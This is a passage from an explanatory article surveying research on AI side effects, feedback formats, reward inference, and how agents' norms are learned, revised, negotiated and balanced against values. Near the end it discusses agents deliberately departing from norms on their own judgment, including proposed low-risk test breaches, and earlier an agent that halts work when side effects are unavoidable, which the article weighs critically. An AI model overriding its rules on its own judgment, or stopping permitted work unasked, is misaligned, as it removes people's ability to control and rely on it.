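A large gap means the answers contradicted the model. The next round's questions are divided among the clusters in proportion to their gaps, with at least one question per cluster. The selected states are the *critical states*.

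Suppose the robot asks six questions per round, and its first model gives every action a 0.98 probability of being harmless, 0.01 of doing mild damage, and 0.01 of doing severe damage. These numbers are made up, and for simplicity the only action is to drive straight on. The clusters start with equal weights, so each gets two questions. The robot asks for plain approval.

| Squares | Answer | Label | Gap in bits | Weight | Questions in the next round |
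|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vase | Approved | Harmless | 0.03 | 0.002 | 1 |
| Vase on a hard floor | Rejected | Severe | 6.64 | 0.499 | 2 |
| Vase on a carpet | Rejected | Severe | 6.64 | 0.499 | 3 |

Rounding leaves one question over, which goes to the cluster with the highest weight. Here there is a tie, and the carpet gets the question. The robot has learned not to waste questions on empty floor, but it has also mislabelled the vases on the carpet, because plain approval gives people no way to answer "mild".

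The robot next trains a classifier that predicts the severity of an action from the features. Anand and Saisubramanian use a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the label. Its predictions, $q^t$, apply to squares that nobody has judged. The method then chooses the format for the next round:

$$f^*=\arg\max_f\;\frac{\psi(f)}{V_f\cdot C(f)}+\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_f+\epsilon}}.$$

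ψ(f) is the probability that the person answers in format f, and C(f) is the time or effort that an answer costs them. $V_f$ is the average of $D_{KL}(p^t\|q^t)$ over the critical states, and $n_f$ counts how often the robot has received feedback in that format. The small constant ε prevents division by zero when $n_f$ is zero. The square root favours formats that the robot has rarely used.

Anand and Saisubramanian call $V_f$ the information gain of a format, and a rule that seeks information would normally multiply by a gain. But the robot calculates $V_f$ after it has retrained its model, so the number measures how far the new model still disagrees with the answers. A small $V_f$ means that the robot has absorbed them. Dividing by it favours formats that the robot can learn from, just as dividing by C(f) favours formats that cost people little. ($V_f$ starts at zero, so engineers also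 need some convention for formats that the robot has never tried.)

A small remaining divergence doesn't prove that the answers led to the right conclusions. Suppose that after the first round the classifier predicts severe damage with probability 0.9 for both kinds of vase. It fits the approvals well, and $V_f$ for plain approval is 0.11 bits. In the second round the robot asks for annotated approval, and the person says that breaking a vase on a carpet is only mildly bad. The data now contain two "severe" labels and three "mild" ones for squares with identical features. If the classifier predicts mild damage there with probability 0.6, $V_f$ for annotated approval is 0.42 bits. All else being equal, that term of the rule now favours plain approval, which produced the wrong labels. The square root still gives the annotated format some chance of being selected.

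The method requires ψ and C before it starts, which an expert can specify or the robot can learn from earlier interactions. Neither changes with time or place, but an owner may be happy to correct a robot on a quiet afternoon and refuse while she is cooking.

There is some evidence that people will cooperate. In a 2021 survey of attitudes to side effects, Saisubramanian, Roberts and Zilberstein found that users were generally willing to give feedback in more than one format and to make small changes to their surroundings, such as rolling up a rug. Users would also tolerate side effects that are not safety-critical, although they wanted as few as possible. Because respondents only said what they would do, the survey doesn't show how many questions people would answer in a month of living with a robot.

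### Results in four simulated tests

Anand and Saisubramanian tested the method in four domains, including the vase test above. In the navigation test, a robot crosses a city where driving on grass is a mild side effect and driving on grass with puddles is a severe one. In the pushing test, a robot moves a box through hazard zones and can prevent damage by wrapping the box first. In the Atari game Freeway, a chicken crosses a road with ten cars, and a collision counts as severe.

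Adaptive selection matched or beat the alternatives in all four tests. The alternatives included always choosing the least demanding format and asking about random states. The best order of formats varied between tests. In the pushing test, demonstrations followed by corrections gave lower penalties on a small budget, while in the vase test starting with corrections worked better. A designer could hardly know the best order in advance, which is a good argument for letting the agent adapt.

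Reducing side effects usually raised the cost of completing the task. The average costs shown here exclude the penalties. The columns follow the order in which the article introduces the domains.

| Agent | Navigation | Vase | Pushing | Freeway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores side effects | 36.1 | 36.0 | 39.8 | 61,661 |
| Uses adaptive feedback selection | 49.2 | 63.0 | 46.2 | 1,727 |
| Knows all penalties from the start | 51.4 | 54.5 | 44.6 | 3,760 |

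Anand and Saisubramanian conclude that their method does not substantially affect the task. That is fair for the pushing test, where the cost rose by 16 per cent, but in the vase test the cost rose by 75 per cent and exceeded that of an agent with full knowledge. The 36 per cent rise in the navigation test is uncertain because the standard error is about as large as the difference. Freeway is an exception because each collision knocks the chicken back, so avoiding cars also gets it across sooner. The acceptable extra cost depends on how much slack the owner allows.

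No one answered a robot's questions in any of these tests. A program simulated the feedback in three of them, and the Freeway test used a recorded dataset of people's play and eye movements. Anand and Saisubramanian assume that any feedback is immediate and accurate, and they plan user studies to check this. Late feedback would be a particular problem because the method needs a judgement on one action in one state, and an owner who finds a dirty rug in the evening cannot say which push dirtied it.

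### Asking what the agent may change

If an agent already knows what its actions change, it can ask for permission instead of judgements. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) sort the features of the world into free (the agent may change them), locked (it may not) and unknown. The agent treats every unknown feature as locked until the user answers.

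In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The quickest route crosses a carpet. The others go through a closed door, and some require the robot to move a box first. The algorithm works out the best route for the possible combinations of locked features and keeps only the features that at least one of these routes would change, so it drops a third box and another door. The remaining boxes are worth asking about only if the robot may open the door.

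When the agent may ask only a few questions, it looks for those that it would regret least. If the user in fact permits changes to the set C, let u(Q, C) be the value of the best safe policy after asking about the features in Q. The maximum regret of Q is the most that the agent could lose by not asking about an equally large set Q′:

$$MR(Q)=\max_{Q',\,C}\big[u(Q',C)-u(Q,C)\big].$$

Suppose the box robot can take its usual detour, worth 10, without asking anything. The route over the rug is worth 15, and a route through a closed door is worth 13. The robot may ask about one feature.

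| Question about | Worst case | Value after this question | Value after the other question | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rug | Only the door is free | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| The door | Only the rug is free | 10 | 15 | 5 |

A robot working in an office should ask people about features such as the rug. In 1,500 simulated trials in an office with ten carpets, an algorithm for choosing which features to ask about found a query with the lowest maximum regret and scaled better than an exhaustive search. It beat a simpler heuristic by the most when many features mattered and the agent could ask about only a few.

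Permission can be too broad, however. An owner who lets the robot open a door may expect it to close the door before the cat gets out. Zhang, Durfee and Singh also tried a version in which a door could be free, locked or "revertible", meaning that the robot must restore it by the end. When allowed two questions, the heuristic asked both about the door. Their own algorithm asked whether the door was locked and whether the carpet was, because closing a door takes only one extra step and permission to cross the carpet is worth more.

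A later paper by the same researchers, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, covers agents that start without a safe policy. Such an agent asks about as few features as it can to find a safe policy or prove that none exists. Saisubramanian and colleagues object that the agent stops work if the side effects are unavoidable, even when its user would rather accept some damage than go without the robot.

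### Treating the reward as an answer

Designers have already told the agent something by giving it a reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, treats that reward, $\tilde r$, as evidence about the true reward, $r^*$, that the designer had in mind. The method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment where they develop the agent. In symbols,

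$$P(\tilde r\mid r^*)\propto\exp\big(\beta\,V_{r^*}(\pi_{\tilde r})\big),$$

where $\pi_{\tilde r}$ is the policy that the written reward produces there, $V_{r^*}$ is its value under the true reward, and β expresses how reliable the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

If the box robot's designers developed it in a laboratory without rugs, they would have been equally likely to give it the same reward function whether the true reward penalizes dirty rugs or ignores them. The robot therefore remains uncertain about rugs, and if it plans cautiously, it avoids them even if the owner has never complained. For the same reason, it would avoid a harmless new doormat. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) adds questions for the designer, whose answers can reduce this uncertainty.

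The inference fails if the designers overlooked a fault that was in front of them. If there had been a rug in the laboratory, the agent would treat an unchanged reward as evidence that dirt on rugs doesn't matter, even if nobody had looked at the floor. Such errors seem to be common. In *Building Blocks for Human-AI Alignment*, Booth (2024) found that experts often write rewards that fail to express what they want, even in a trivial setting, and that they write them with a particular learning algorithm in mind. These findings are a good reason not to take a reward literally, but also to doubt that it worked well during development.

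Saisubramanian and colleagues object that the method does not scale to large, complex settings, and that changing a deployed system's reward means testing the whole system again for new risks. They consider the method better suited to safety-critical faults.

### Letting people explain

A choice between two routes shows which one the owner prefers, but it leaves open whether she objects to dirt or to any box on the rug. Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2024), in *MAPLE*, let people add an explanation in ordinary language. Their system describes a preference as a weighted sum of concepts such as speed, safety or scenery:

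$$\omega(\tau)=\sum_i \omega_i\,C_i(\tau).$$

$C_i(\tau)$ is the degree to which route τ satisfies concept i, and $\omega_i$ is the importance of that concept to the user. A language model reads the user's instructions and explanations and proposes likely weights. The user's choices between pairs of routes then adjust them, on the assumption that a person prefers route 1 to route 2 with probability

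$$\frac{e^{\beta\omega(\tau_1)}}{e^{\beta\omega(\tau_1)}+e^{\beta\omega(\tau_2)}}.$$

With β = 1, for example, a user whose weights give the clean route a score of 2 and the quick one a score of 1 would choose the clean route 73 per cent of the time, so the model allows for occasional mistakes. People can also read the weights and object to them before the agent acts.

Mahmud and colleagues tested MAPLE on route planning with real road maps and on a simulated household robot. It learned faster than B-REX, a method that uses only choices, although B-REX came close in route planning as the number of answers grew. In the household test, after five answers, MAPLE with Mistral-7B, a small open model, predicted preferences with an accuracy of 0.92, against 0.82 for B-REX. But with GPT-4o-mini, the extra cost of the resulting behaviour was 3.90, compared with 1.40 for B-REX, because that language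 model inferred badly wrong weights from some instructions. Both language models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, but the result shows that an explanation can make an agent's behaviour worse if the agent misreads it.

In the MAPLE experiments, the most informative questions were often the hardest to answer. Choosing between two almost equally good routes reveals a lot about someone's weights, but many people cannot make that choice. In route planning, the simulated user could answer about 64 per cent of randomly chosen questions but only 43 per cent of those expected to be most informative. MAPLE therefore has a language model screen the best candidates for difficulty, using what the user has said about how hard earlier questions were. This raised the share the user could answer to 58 per cent.

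Screening helps only if the language model does better than chance. In Mahmud and colleagues' analysis, the share of answerable questions it accepts and the share of unanswerable ones it rejects must add up to more than 1. Mistral-7B's total was only 0.95 in route planning, so the researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose total was 1.34. The user was again a program, which declined to answer whenever the two routes scored too similarly on the concepts that mattered most. Real people may guess instead, and their guesses would look the same to the agent as informed answers. Mahmud and colleagues leave user studies to future work.

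### Showing the robot what not to do

A robot that learns to drive from good examples has to work out which features of the scene mattered. A driver who stays on the pavement may be avoiding the grass, the kerb or the traffic. *CRESTE* (Zhang, Sikchi and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by adding counterfactuals, which are paths the driver could have taken but that people consider bad. Saisubramanian and colleagues count CRESTE, MAPLE and adaptive feedback selection among the results of the "No Bad Surprises" project.

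The training has three phases:

1. The system learns a reward from three hours of expert driving.
2. It plans its own paths through the recorded scenes. Where they differ from the expert's, a program shifts a few points on the expert's path at random and plans new paths through them. A person looks at the camera image and marks the bad ones.
3. The system learns the reward again from the good and bad paths, and repeats the last two phases until the reward matches the operator's preferences.

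The learning objective is

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\phi}\;J^{E}(r_\phi)-\big(\alpha J^{S}(r_\phi)+(1-\alpha)J^{\pi}(r_\phi)\big).$$

$J^E$, $J^S$ and $J^\pi$ are the total rewards of the expert's paths, the bad paths and the robot's current policy under the learned reward $r_\phi$. Training adjusts the reward so that the expert's paths score above the other two, and adjusts the policy to bring its total reward closer to the expert's. If α is 0, the system learns from the expert alone. People mark the bad paths on recordings, so nobody has to drive them, and the system doesn't have to treat every path the expert didn't take as bad.

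This is the only method here with a substantial field trial. On routes of about 100 metres through parks, shopping streets and residential areas, counterfactuals reduced operator interventions by about 70 per cent, in familiar and unfamiliar places alike. On an unfamiliar route of 1.9 kilometres, CRESTE needed one intervention, while the best competing system needed 48 and ran out of time after 1.3 kilometres. The long-route comparison is only a single test, but the gap is very large.

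The researchers did not count interventions made to give way to vehicles. CRESTE uses only its current sensor readings, so it is weak at escaping dead ends and negotiating with pedestrians. Marking more bad paths wouldn't help with either problem. The designers still have to manually set the balance between reaching the goal and following people's preferences.

### Apologising as a way of asking

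The agent can also start the exchange itself after it has done something wrong. *AI apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2023) proposes a framework called Act-Assess-Apologise. When the agent recognises that its behaviour was undesirable, it acknowledges the fault, explains it, states how it will behave in future, and then changes its behaviour to match. In a test with two kinds of side effect, the agent was almost always right about when to apologise and for what in several non-trivial configurations. In some scenarios it then avoided the side effects completely.

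An apology takes little effort from the user and shows her what the agent thinks it did wrong. If the box robot apologises for dirtying the rug and promises to take the long way round, the owner can reply that the rug needed a wash anyway and that she minded the noise. Without her correction, the robot would have started pushing boxes along the longer route, which passes the baby's room.

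## How is a norm revised, and whose expectations should it follow?

The owner has now told the box robot that the noise bothers her, but she only minds it while the baby is asleep. The rule she wants therefore starts when the baby falls asleep and ends when the baby wakes, and during that time the robot must not push a box past the baby's room. Someone has to write this rule in a form that a monitor can check. If other people live in the house, someone also has to decide whose wishes the rule should follow.

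### Norms with a beginning and an end

A *conditional norm* consists of a condition that starts it, a state that it prohibits or requires, and a deadline that ends it. Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2021), in *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision*, write it as a triple:

$$(\phi_C,\;Z(\phi_Z),\;\phi_D),\qquad Z\in\{P,O\}.$$

The owner's rule is (*asleep*, P(*pushing past the baby's room*), *awake*), where P stands for a prohibition. The care robot's SLEEC rule, to call for help within four minutes of a fall, has the same three parts but is an obligation, written O.

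A *trace* is a finite sequence of states, such as the record of one delivery. It breaks a prohibition if the prohibited state occurs after the condition has held and before the deadline. It breaks an obligation if the deadline arrives and the required state has not occurred since the condition held. An obligation whose deadline never comes can't be broken, because the robot could always meet it later. "The robot must put the box away" therefore needs a deadline before a monitor can report a violation. Checking a trace is quick because the time it takes grows linearly with the trace's length.

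### Relaxation, strengthening and replacement

Engineers can compare an old norm with a new one by the behaviour that each forbids. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018), in *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, write Viol(M, N) for the set of possible paths through a system M that break at least one norm in the set N. If designers revise N to N′, they can compare Viol(M, N) with Viol(M, N′).

- The revision is a *relaxation* if Viol(M, N′) is a proper subset of Viol(M, N). Agents may do everything they could do before, and something more.
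- It is a *strengthening* if Viol(M, N′) is a proper superset of Viol(M, N). Agents lose some of their options and gain none.
- Otherwise it is a *replacement*, which Dell'Anna and colleagues call an alteration. It usually allows some behaviour that used to be forbidden and forbids some that used to be allowed.

In one of their examples, cars may not exceed 15 km/h on a road 10 km long, and the designers want no car to spend more than 35 minutes there. At 15 km/h the trip takes 40 minutes, so every car that obeys the norm misses the target. Designers can relax any of the three parts:

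| Part | How to relax a prohibition | Example | Fastest legal trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Make it hold in fewer situations | The limit applies only in heavy traffic | Still 40 minutes in heavy traffic |
| Prohibited state | Make it narrower | The limit rises to 20 km/h | 30 minutes |
| Deadline | Make it come sooner | The limit ends halfway along the road | 20 minutes for the first half, then no limit |

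All three changes are relaxations, but the first doesn't solve the problem when traffic is heavy. Designers could also leave the norm alone and cut the fine from €10,000 to €5, but that might meet the target only because more drivers would break the norm.

Dell'Anna and colleagues treat an earlier deadline as a relaxation for obligations too. This is right for an obligation to maintain a condition, such as staying below 50 km/h until the end of the road. But an earlier deadline tightens an obligation to get something done, because a robot that has to call for help within two minutes has less freedom than one that has four.

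Relaxing a norm can't forbid anything that used to be allowed, but it may again allow the behaviour the norm was meant to prevent. Strengthening a norm carries the opposite risk, that it may forbid acceptable behaviour that used to be allowed. Replacing a norm carries both risks, and Dell'Anna and colleagues warn that the effects of a replacement are hard to predict.

### Learning a revision from labelled traces

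People often know which outcomes they want but not which rule would produce them. "No collisions" is a sensible aim for a traffic system but doesn't work as a norm, because no driver fully controls whether a collision happens. Records of past trips may show that collisions happen at high speed, which suggests a norm drivers can follow, such as a speed limit.

To revise a norm from data, someone first labels each trace good or bad. A program then searches for a norm that the agents obeyed in every good trace and broke in every bad one. The labels can reflect anything people care about, and people don't need to give the program their reasons.

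Suppose self-driving cars follow the norm (*zone*, P(*fast*), *exit*), which forbids them to exceed 30 km/h (*fast*) from when they enter a school zone until they leave it. Passengers complain that the cars drive too slowly past the school at night. The company collects five trips and asks people to label them. Conditions stay the same throughout each trip.

| Trip | Label | Original norm | Only while the school is open | Only when children are in the street |
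|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday 8:30, children about, 25 km/h | Good | Obeyed | Obeyed | Obeyed |
| Weekday 8:30, children about, 45 km/h | Bad | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| Weekday 23:00, street empty, 45 km/h | Good | Broken (wrong) | Obeyed | Obeyed |
| Saturday football match, school closed, children about, 45 km/h | Bad | Broken | Obeyed (wrong) | Broken |
| Weekday 10:30, lessons on, street empty, 45 km/h | Good | Broken (wrong) | Broken (wrong) | Obeyed |

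The original norm is too broad and gets two trips wrong. Limiting it to school hours seems the obvious repair, but this also gets two wrong, including the football match, where it would let a car speed past children. The revised triple that fits all five labels is

$$(zone\wedge children,\;P(fast),\;exit).$$

This is a relaxation, because the new condition holds in fewer states and nothing else has changed.

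A small difference in the definition can change who breaks the norm. Suppose every car is doing 50 km/h as it leaves the zone. In the 2021 definition, the deadline cancels a prohibition only if it falls strictly before the prohibited state, so even the careful driver in the first row would break the norm on leaving. The definition in *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2022) also cancels the prohibition if the deadline arrives in the same state, and the table follows this version.

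The revised norm has a fault that doesn't show up in any of the five trips. If a car is doing 45 km/h in an empty street and a child comes round the corner, the norm's condition and its prohibited state hold at once, so the car has broken the norm before it can brake. An obligation would work better here, requiring the car to slow to 30 km/h within three seconds if it is going faster than that when children appear.

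People may also disagree about the fifth label. Passengers may call the 10:30 trip good because nobody was in the street, while parents may call it bad because a class could come out at any time. With the parents' label, the norm that fits the data applies whenever the school is open *or* children are around. The program can find either version of the norm, but it can't determine which label is right.

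### How hard is the search?

In the 2021 paper, Dell'Anna and colleagues prove that deciding whether a suitable prohibition exists is *NP-complete*, and that the same holds for obligations. A program can check a proposed norm quickly, but no known method finds a suitable one quickly in every case. Such a method would also lead to fast solutions for many other problems that have no known fast solution.

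The proof turns a standard logic puzzle into a search for a norm. The puzzle, 3SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies a list of clauses, each of which needs at least one of three things to be true. The proof proceeds as follows:

1. Two special states, s and t, appear in traces chosen so that s has to be the condition and t the prohibited state. Only the deadline remains to be found.
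2. Each variable gets one state that stands for "true" and one for "false". Further traces ensure that exactly one of these two states counts as a deadline.
3. Each clause becomes a good trace that starts at s, passes through the states for its three options, and ends at t. The trace obeys the norm only if a deadline falls between s and t, which means that at least one of the three options is true.

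A deadline that fits all the traces is therefore a solution to the puzzle, so finding one must be at least as hard.

Engineers seldom design a norm from scratch, and people who have accepted a norm may prefer a small change to a new rule. But finding a revision within a given distance of the old norm is also NP-complete, whether the distance is the number of alternatives added and removed or another measure that is easy to compute. If the permitted distance is large enough, any norm qualifies, and the task is the same as the original search for a norm.

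Sometimes no norm fits people's expectations. Suppose a monitor records a taxi's state once a minute, and residents accept a taxi that waits outside a house for one minute before driving on, but not one that waits for two. The second taxi's trace differs from the first only by repeating the waiting state, and Dell'Anna and colleagues note that no conditional norm or set of conditional norms can separate two such traces. To write the norm that the residents want, engineers would first have to add the waiting time to the state.

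### A faster method that settles for less

In the 2022 paper, Dell'Anna and colleagues give up on a perfect fit and look for a norm that is better than the old one. Their method, Data-Driven Norm Revision (DDNR), has two stages. It first generates candidates by making each part of the norm more or less specific, using facts that were true at relevant points in the traces. For the school zone, it would find *children* among the facts that held when cars broke the norm, and try adding it to the condition. It then selects the candidate with the highest accuracy:

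$$acc=\frac{\text{good traces that obey the norm}+\text{bad traces that break it}}{\text{all traces}}.$$

The original school norm scores 3/5 and the revised one scores 5/5. DDNR limits how many combinations it tries, which keeps the computation manageable but means it may miss a better norm.

The researchers tested DDNR in a traffic simulator with cars and lorries on 10 km of motorway. They ran 100 simulations, each with 1,500 vehicles and a randomly chosen speed norm that a quarter of the drivers ignored. A trip was labelled good if the vehicle's carbon dioxide emissions stayed below 100 grams per second and it finished within 450 seconds. DDNR received the labels but not these criteria.

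| Norm | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 54% |
| After relaxation | 56% |
| After strengthening | 75% |
| After replacement | 78% |

About half the trips were good, so the original norms did little better than calling every trip good. Most of these norms were too weak, so relaxing them hardly helped. Selecting revised norms by accuracy also prevented many bad repairs. When the researchers picked a strengthened norm at random from the candidates, the share of trips that were good but forbidden rose by 25 percentage points on average, compared with 3 points when they picked the most accurate one.

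The gains were much smaller on new data. On trips held back from the same simulations, the revised norms still reached 78 per cent. On trips from separate simulations with no norm in force, they reached 59 per cent, against 50 per cent for the originals. This second test matters more for a deployed system, because people and machines behave differently once a rule changes, and records made under the old rule no longer predict that behaviour well. The experiments measured only how well the norms sorted recorded trips, not whether traffic would become cleaner or faster under the new ones.

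DDNR can even push a norm in the wrong direction. If a speed limit is so low that it causes a traffic jam, every vehicle obeys it and every trip is bad. The method can only propose stricter limits from such data, although the designers need to relax this one. Dell'Anna and colleagues recommend collecting data under several norms, or under none. For a robot in service, that would mean deliberately trying rules that might be worse.

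The method treats the labels as correct, but also works if people label identical traces differently. In the paper's example, a lorry's behaviour gets a good label nine times and a bad one once, because it coincided with a traffic jam that time. A norm that forbids this behaviour scores badly, so DDNR tends to allow it. This is sensible when the bad label is due to a coincidence. But if the good labels come from nine passengers and the bad one from a pedestrian, the same scoring lets the passengers outvote the pedestrian.

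### Revising a norm in conversation

An owner with one robot doesn't have 1,500 labelled traces, but she could discuss the rule with the robot instead. *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes a system for doing this. In its example, a robot goes shopping for a pair of glasses and a watch but has enough money for only one. It has a rule to leave the shop with everything and a more important rule not to take anything it hasn't paid for.

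The user can ask the robot why it didn't bring everything. The robot works out a course of action in which it would have done so, compares the rules broken in each case, and explains that it would have had to steal the glasses. If the user then tells it to suppose that it didn't have to bring everything, the robot works out what it would have done under the remaining rules. In the published example, it would have left the shop, which breaks no rule but isn't what a user who wants a watch would intend. The user can find this out before she adopts the change with the command "make it so".

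This approach lets a person inspect the consequences of a revision, which measuring accuracy on old traces does not. But she has to think of the right hypothetical, and the robot answers for one situation at a time. The system also handles only simple rules about what must always or eventually be true, and a user has to state a rule exactly to remove it.

It is still unclear who should be allowed to change a robot's norms. Kasenberg and colleagues assume that a new norm takes priority over all older ones. If the user removed the rule to bring everything and then added it again, it would outrank the rule against stealing, and theft would become the robot's best option. They suggest accepting removals only from trusted users, or making some moral norms impossible to remove. The second safeguard would not prevent this theft, because the rule against stealing is outranked rather than removed.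 Designers would also have to stop users from adding norms that outrank it. Deciding whom to trust is hard too, since the owner of a household robot, her teenage son and a visiting nurse may all have good reasons to instruct it.

### Negotiating a norm

If several parties have a legitimate say in a norm, they can negotiate it. *Nova* (Aydoğan, Kafalı and colleagues, 2021) presents a software agent that negotiates norms with people. In its test case, a government agency wants access to patients' records for national security, and a hospital wants to protect privacy. The parties take turns proposing a norm, and each can revise the other's last offer by changing who it applies to, what it requires and under what condition, or whether it permits or forbids an action.

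A typical negotiation starts with the agency asking for unrestricted access for all its staff. The hospital responds by prohibiting access. The agency then offers to present a case before it gets access, and the hospital accepts this but limits access to a single officer.

Nova scores each change by the values it helps or harms. Suppose the hospital gives privacy a weight of 0.7 and national security a weight of 0.3. Limiting access to one officer helps privacy but harms security, so it scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 for the hospital and −0.4 for an agency with the opposite weights. Nova begins by asking for a lot and concedes more as the deadline approaches.

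Sixteen computer science students played the government agency, once against Nova and once against a simpler program that conceded one step per round regardless of the time left. Seven had instructions to obtain unrestricted access, while the other nine could settle for one officer with a case.

| Measure | Unrestricted access: Nova / simpler program | One officer: Nova / simpler program |
|---|---|---|
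| Average score of both sides (0–1) | 0.50 / 0.28 | 0.50 / 0.33 |
| Rounds needed | 8.7 / 11.0 | 8.6 / 9.8 |
| Students' rating of the agreement (0–10) | 6.4 / 3.7 | 7.8 / 4.6 |

On average, Nova reached better agreements faster, as the abstract reports, but none of the differences in joint score or number of rounds was significant at the usual 95 per cent level. The students' ratings differed significantly only in the group that could compromise. With so few participants, the experiment is little more than an encouraging pilot.

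The patients, whose records are at stake, took no part in the negotiation. The parties could make patient consent a condition of access, but the joint score averaged only the hospital's and the agency's results. An agreement can therefore score well even if it benefits both negotiators and harms the patients.

Negotiating every rule from scratch would also take too long. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) suggests that agents could follow learned rules in familiar situations, adjust them in new ones, and agree on new norms when this is feasible and worth the effort. In the paper's experiments, the agents only learned and obeyed existing norms.

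### Keeping values and norms in balance

An agreement may not last, because people join, leave and change their minds. In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) propose treating revision as a continuing process. They consider systems in which software agents act for people and organisations under shared norms. Such a system is in *value–norm equilibrium* when its norms fit its members' values, so that members can act on those values while following the norms.

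A mismatch can arise when a norm outlives its purpose, as a vaccination requirement does once a pandemic has ended. It can also arise when people ignore a norm, as most passengers may do with a strict mask rule. A norm can also suit the majority but fail a minority. The researchers give the example of a lung patient whose colleagues don't wear masks.

In the proposal, the organisation can restore the balance by revising its norms, or members can do so by reconsidering how much weight they give to different values. Ajmeri and colleagues argue that a system needs both. If only the norms change, the organisation may keep changing them to suit passing or eccentric demands. If members never reconsider, the norms may have to become more and more rigid or complicated. Speed also matters, because people can't coordinate around norms that change too fast, and norms that change too slowly become irrelevant.

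Engineers would need ways to measure the mismatch between a norm and people's expectations. A single breach may be noise, but a pattern of breaches and complaints is evidence that the norm no longer fits. High compliance doesn't prove that a norm fits, because people may obey only out of fear of punishment. Any measure also has to combine the views of majorities and minorities, and how designers choose to combine them largely decides whose values prevail.

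The proposal is a research agenda with no experiment, and nobody yet knows how large a mismatch should trigger a revision. Asking members to reconsider their values is also risky, because an organisation that receives complaints can always conclude that the people complaining should change. If Waymo had told the residents of the Atlanta cul-de-sac to reflect on their dislike of empty taxis, the mismatch might have shrunk without any improvement on the street. Ajmeri and colleagues want the process to preserve people's autonomy, but they have not yet designed the safeguards for this.

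Judging by its title, the related paper *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* by Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues starts from values and selects norms to match. This avoids pressuring members to change, but somebody must first state the society's values.

### When should an agent break a norm?

A norm will sometimes give the wrong answer, however often people revise it. Under the original rule, a car carrying a badly injured passenger past the school at night would have to slow to 30 km/h. *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems* argues that a responsible agent has to respect the norms that apply to it but depart from them when following them blindly may lead to a worse outcome. It draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who distinguished kinds of claim that a speaker may have to defend. In the car's case, the objective claim is that the passenger is in danger, the subjective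 claim is that the car is speeding for that reason, and the practical claim is that saving a life justifies speeding. Like the white fence, such a departure is still a violation and not an exception, so the car owes people an explanation.

The main difficulty with letting an agent depart from a norm is that it judges outcomes with the same incomplete specification that makes surprises possible. The box robot's original model contained no dirt, so if it could break norms to get a better outcome, it would conclude that it should cross the rug. Permission to depart also removes the main advantage of a constraint, because a large gain can outweigh the norm again. The argument for allowing departures is therefore strongest when people can check the agent's reasons, the agent reports what it did, and any harm from a mistake is mild or reversible, which is hard to ensure with a speeding car.

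Reported departures can also improve the norm. If people approve of a departure, it becomes a good trace in which the agent broke the norm, which is the evidence needed to relax it. Ajmeri and colleagues propose that agents also test a norm's limits deliberately, through low-risk breaches that serve their users' values. That might suit an office with willing participants, but people on a public street have not agreed to take part.

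### The user, the people affected or a public rule

Most of the methods for learning from feedback get it from the user, who knows her home, lives with the results and can usually answer a question. Accountability is another reason to follow the user's expectations. Ajmeri and colleagues hold that the person or organisation behind an agent is accountable for what it does, and more so the more autonomous it is. It would be unfair to hold people accountable for behaviour they could not change. But a user can benefit from behaviour that leaves other people worse off. For example, travelling at 45 km/h saves the passenger in a hurry a minute but puts most of the risk on the children.

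That is a good reason to listen to the people affected. Singh argues in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* that a responsible agent has to accommodate its own users' wishes and, through other agents, the wishes of those agents' users. This could work when two delivery robots meet in a corridor and each represents someone. But many of the people affected have no agent to represent them, and some, like the sleeping baby, can't express a view at all. There may also be too many people to ask. If every resident could veto traffic on their own street, the cars would have no route left, and if only complaints counted, the cars would move to the streets where people complain least.

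A public rule avoids these problems because everyone can know it in advance and nobody has to negotiate at the kerb. Chopra and Singh (2018), in *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large*, favour governance that takes account of stakeholders' values, the norms on agents and the outcomes of agents' actions, with accountability for the results. They add that a system's norms give each agent a practical basis for its decisions. Yet a public rule has to be simple enough to cover cases that its writers never saw, and it may reflect the interests of whoever had most influence over its drafting. The original school norm was a public rule, and it was wrong for most hours of the week.

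A user's authority to revise a norm could depend on whom the norm protects and whether the change relaxes or strengthens it. A user should be free to relax norms that protect only her, so she can let the robot cross her rug again. If a norm protects other people, relaxing it should require their agreement or a public decision, even if the user owns the machine. Users could have more freedom to strengthen such norms, but within limits, because a car whose owner caps its speed at 10 km/h holds up everyone behind it.

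For the school zone, this would mean passengers could not relax the norm by themselves, even if they supplied most of the labels. Parents and other residents would help decide how to label the 10:30 trip. If they considered it bad, the limit would apply throughout school hours and at other times when children are around. The cars could still go faster at 23:00, when the street is empty.

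## How can behaviour be changed to meet a new norm without giving up the task?

After parents and passengers agree on a speed limit near the school, the cars still follow their old policy. Engineers want to replace it with the policy that does the job best among those that meet the norm, a problem known as constrained maximisation. Keeping all the cars in the depot would satisfy the limit, but they wouldn't carry any passengers.

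Suppose the owner of the box robot asks only that the box stay off the rug with probability at least 0.75. Let q be the probability that the robot takes the clean route. The route over the rug is worth 15 and the clean one 10, so the value of the policy is 10q + 15(1 − q) = 15 − 5q. The best policy that meets the norm has q = 0.75 and a value of 11.25. This is easy to work out by hand with two routes, but a policy for a larger problem has a probability for every action in every state, and changing one alters the effect of the others.

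### Three ways to repair the drone's policy

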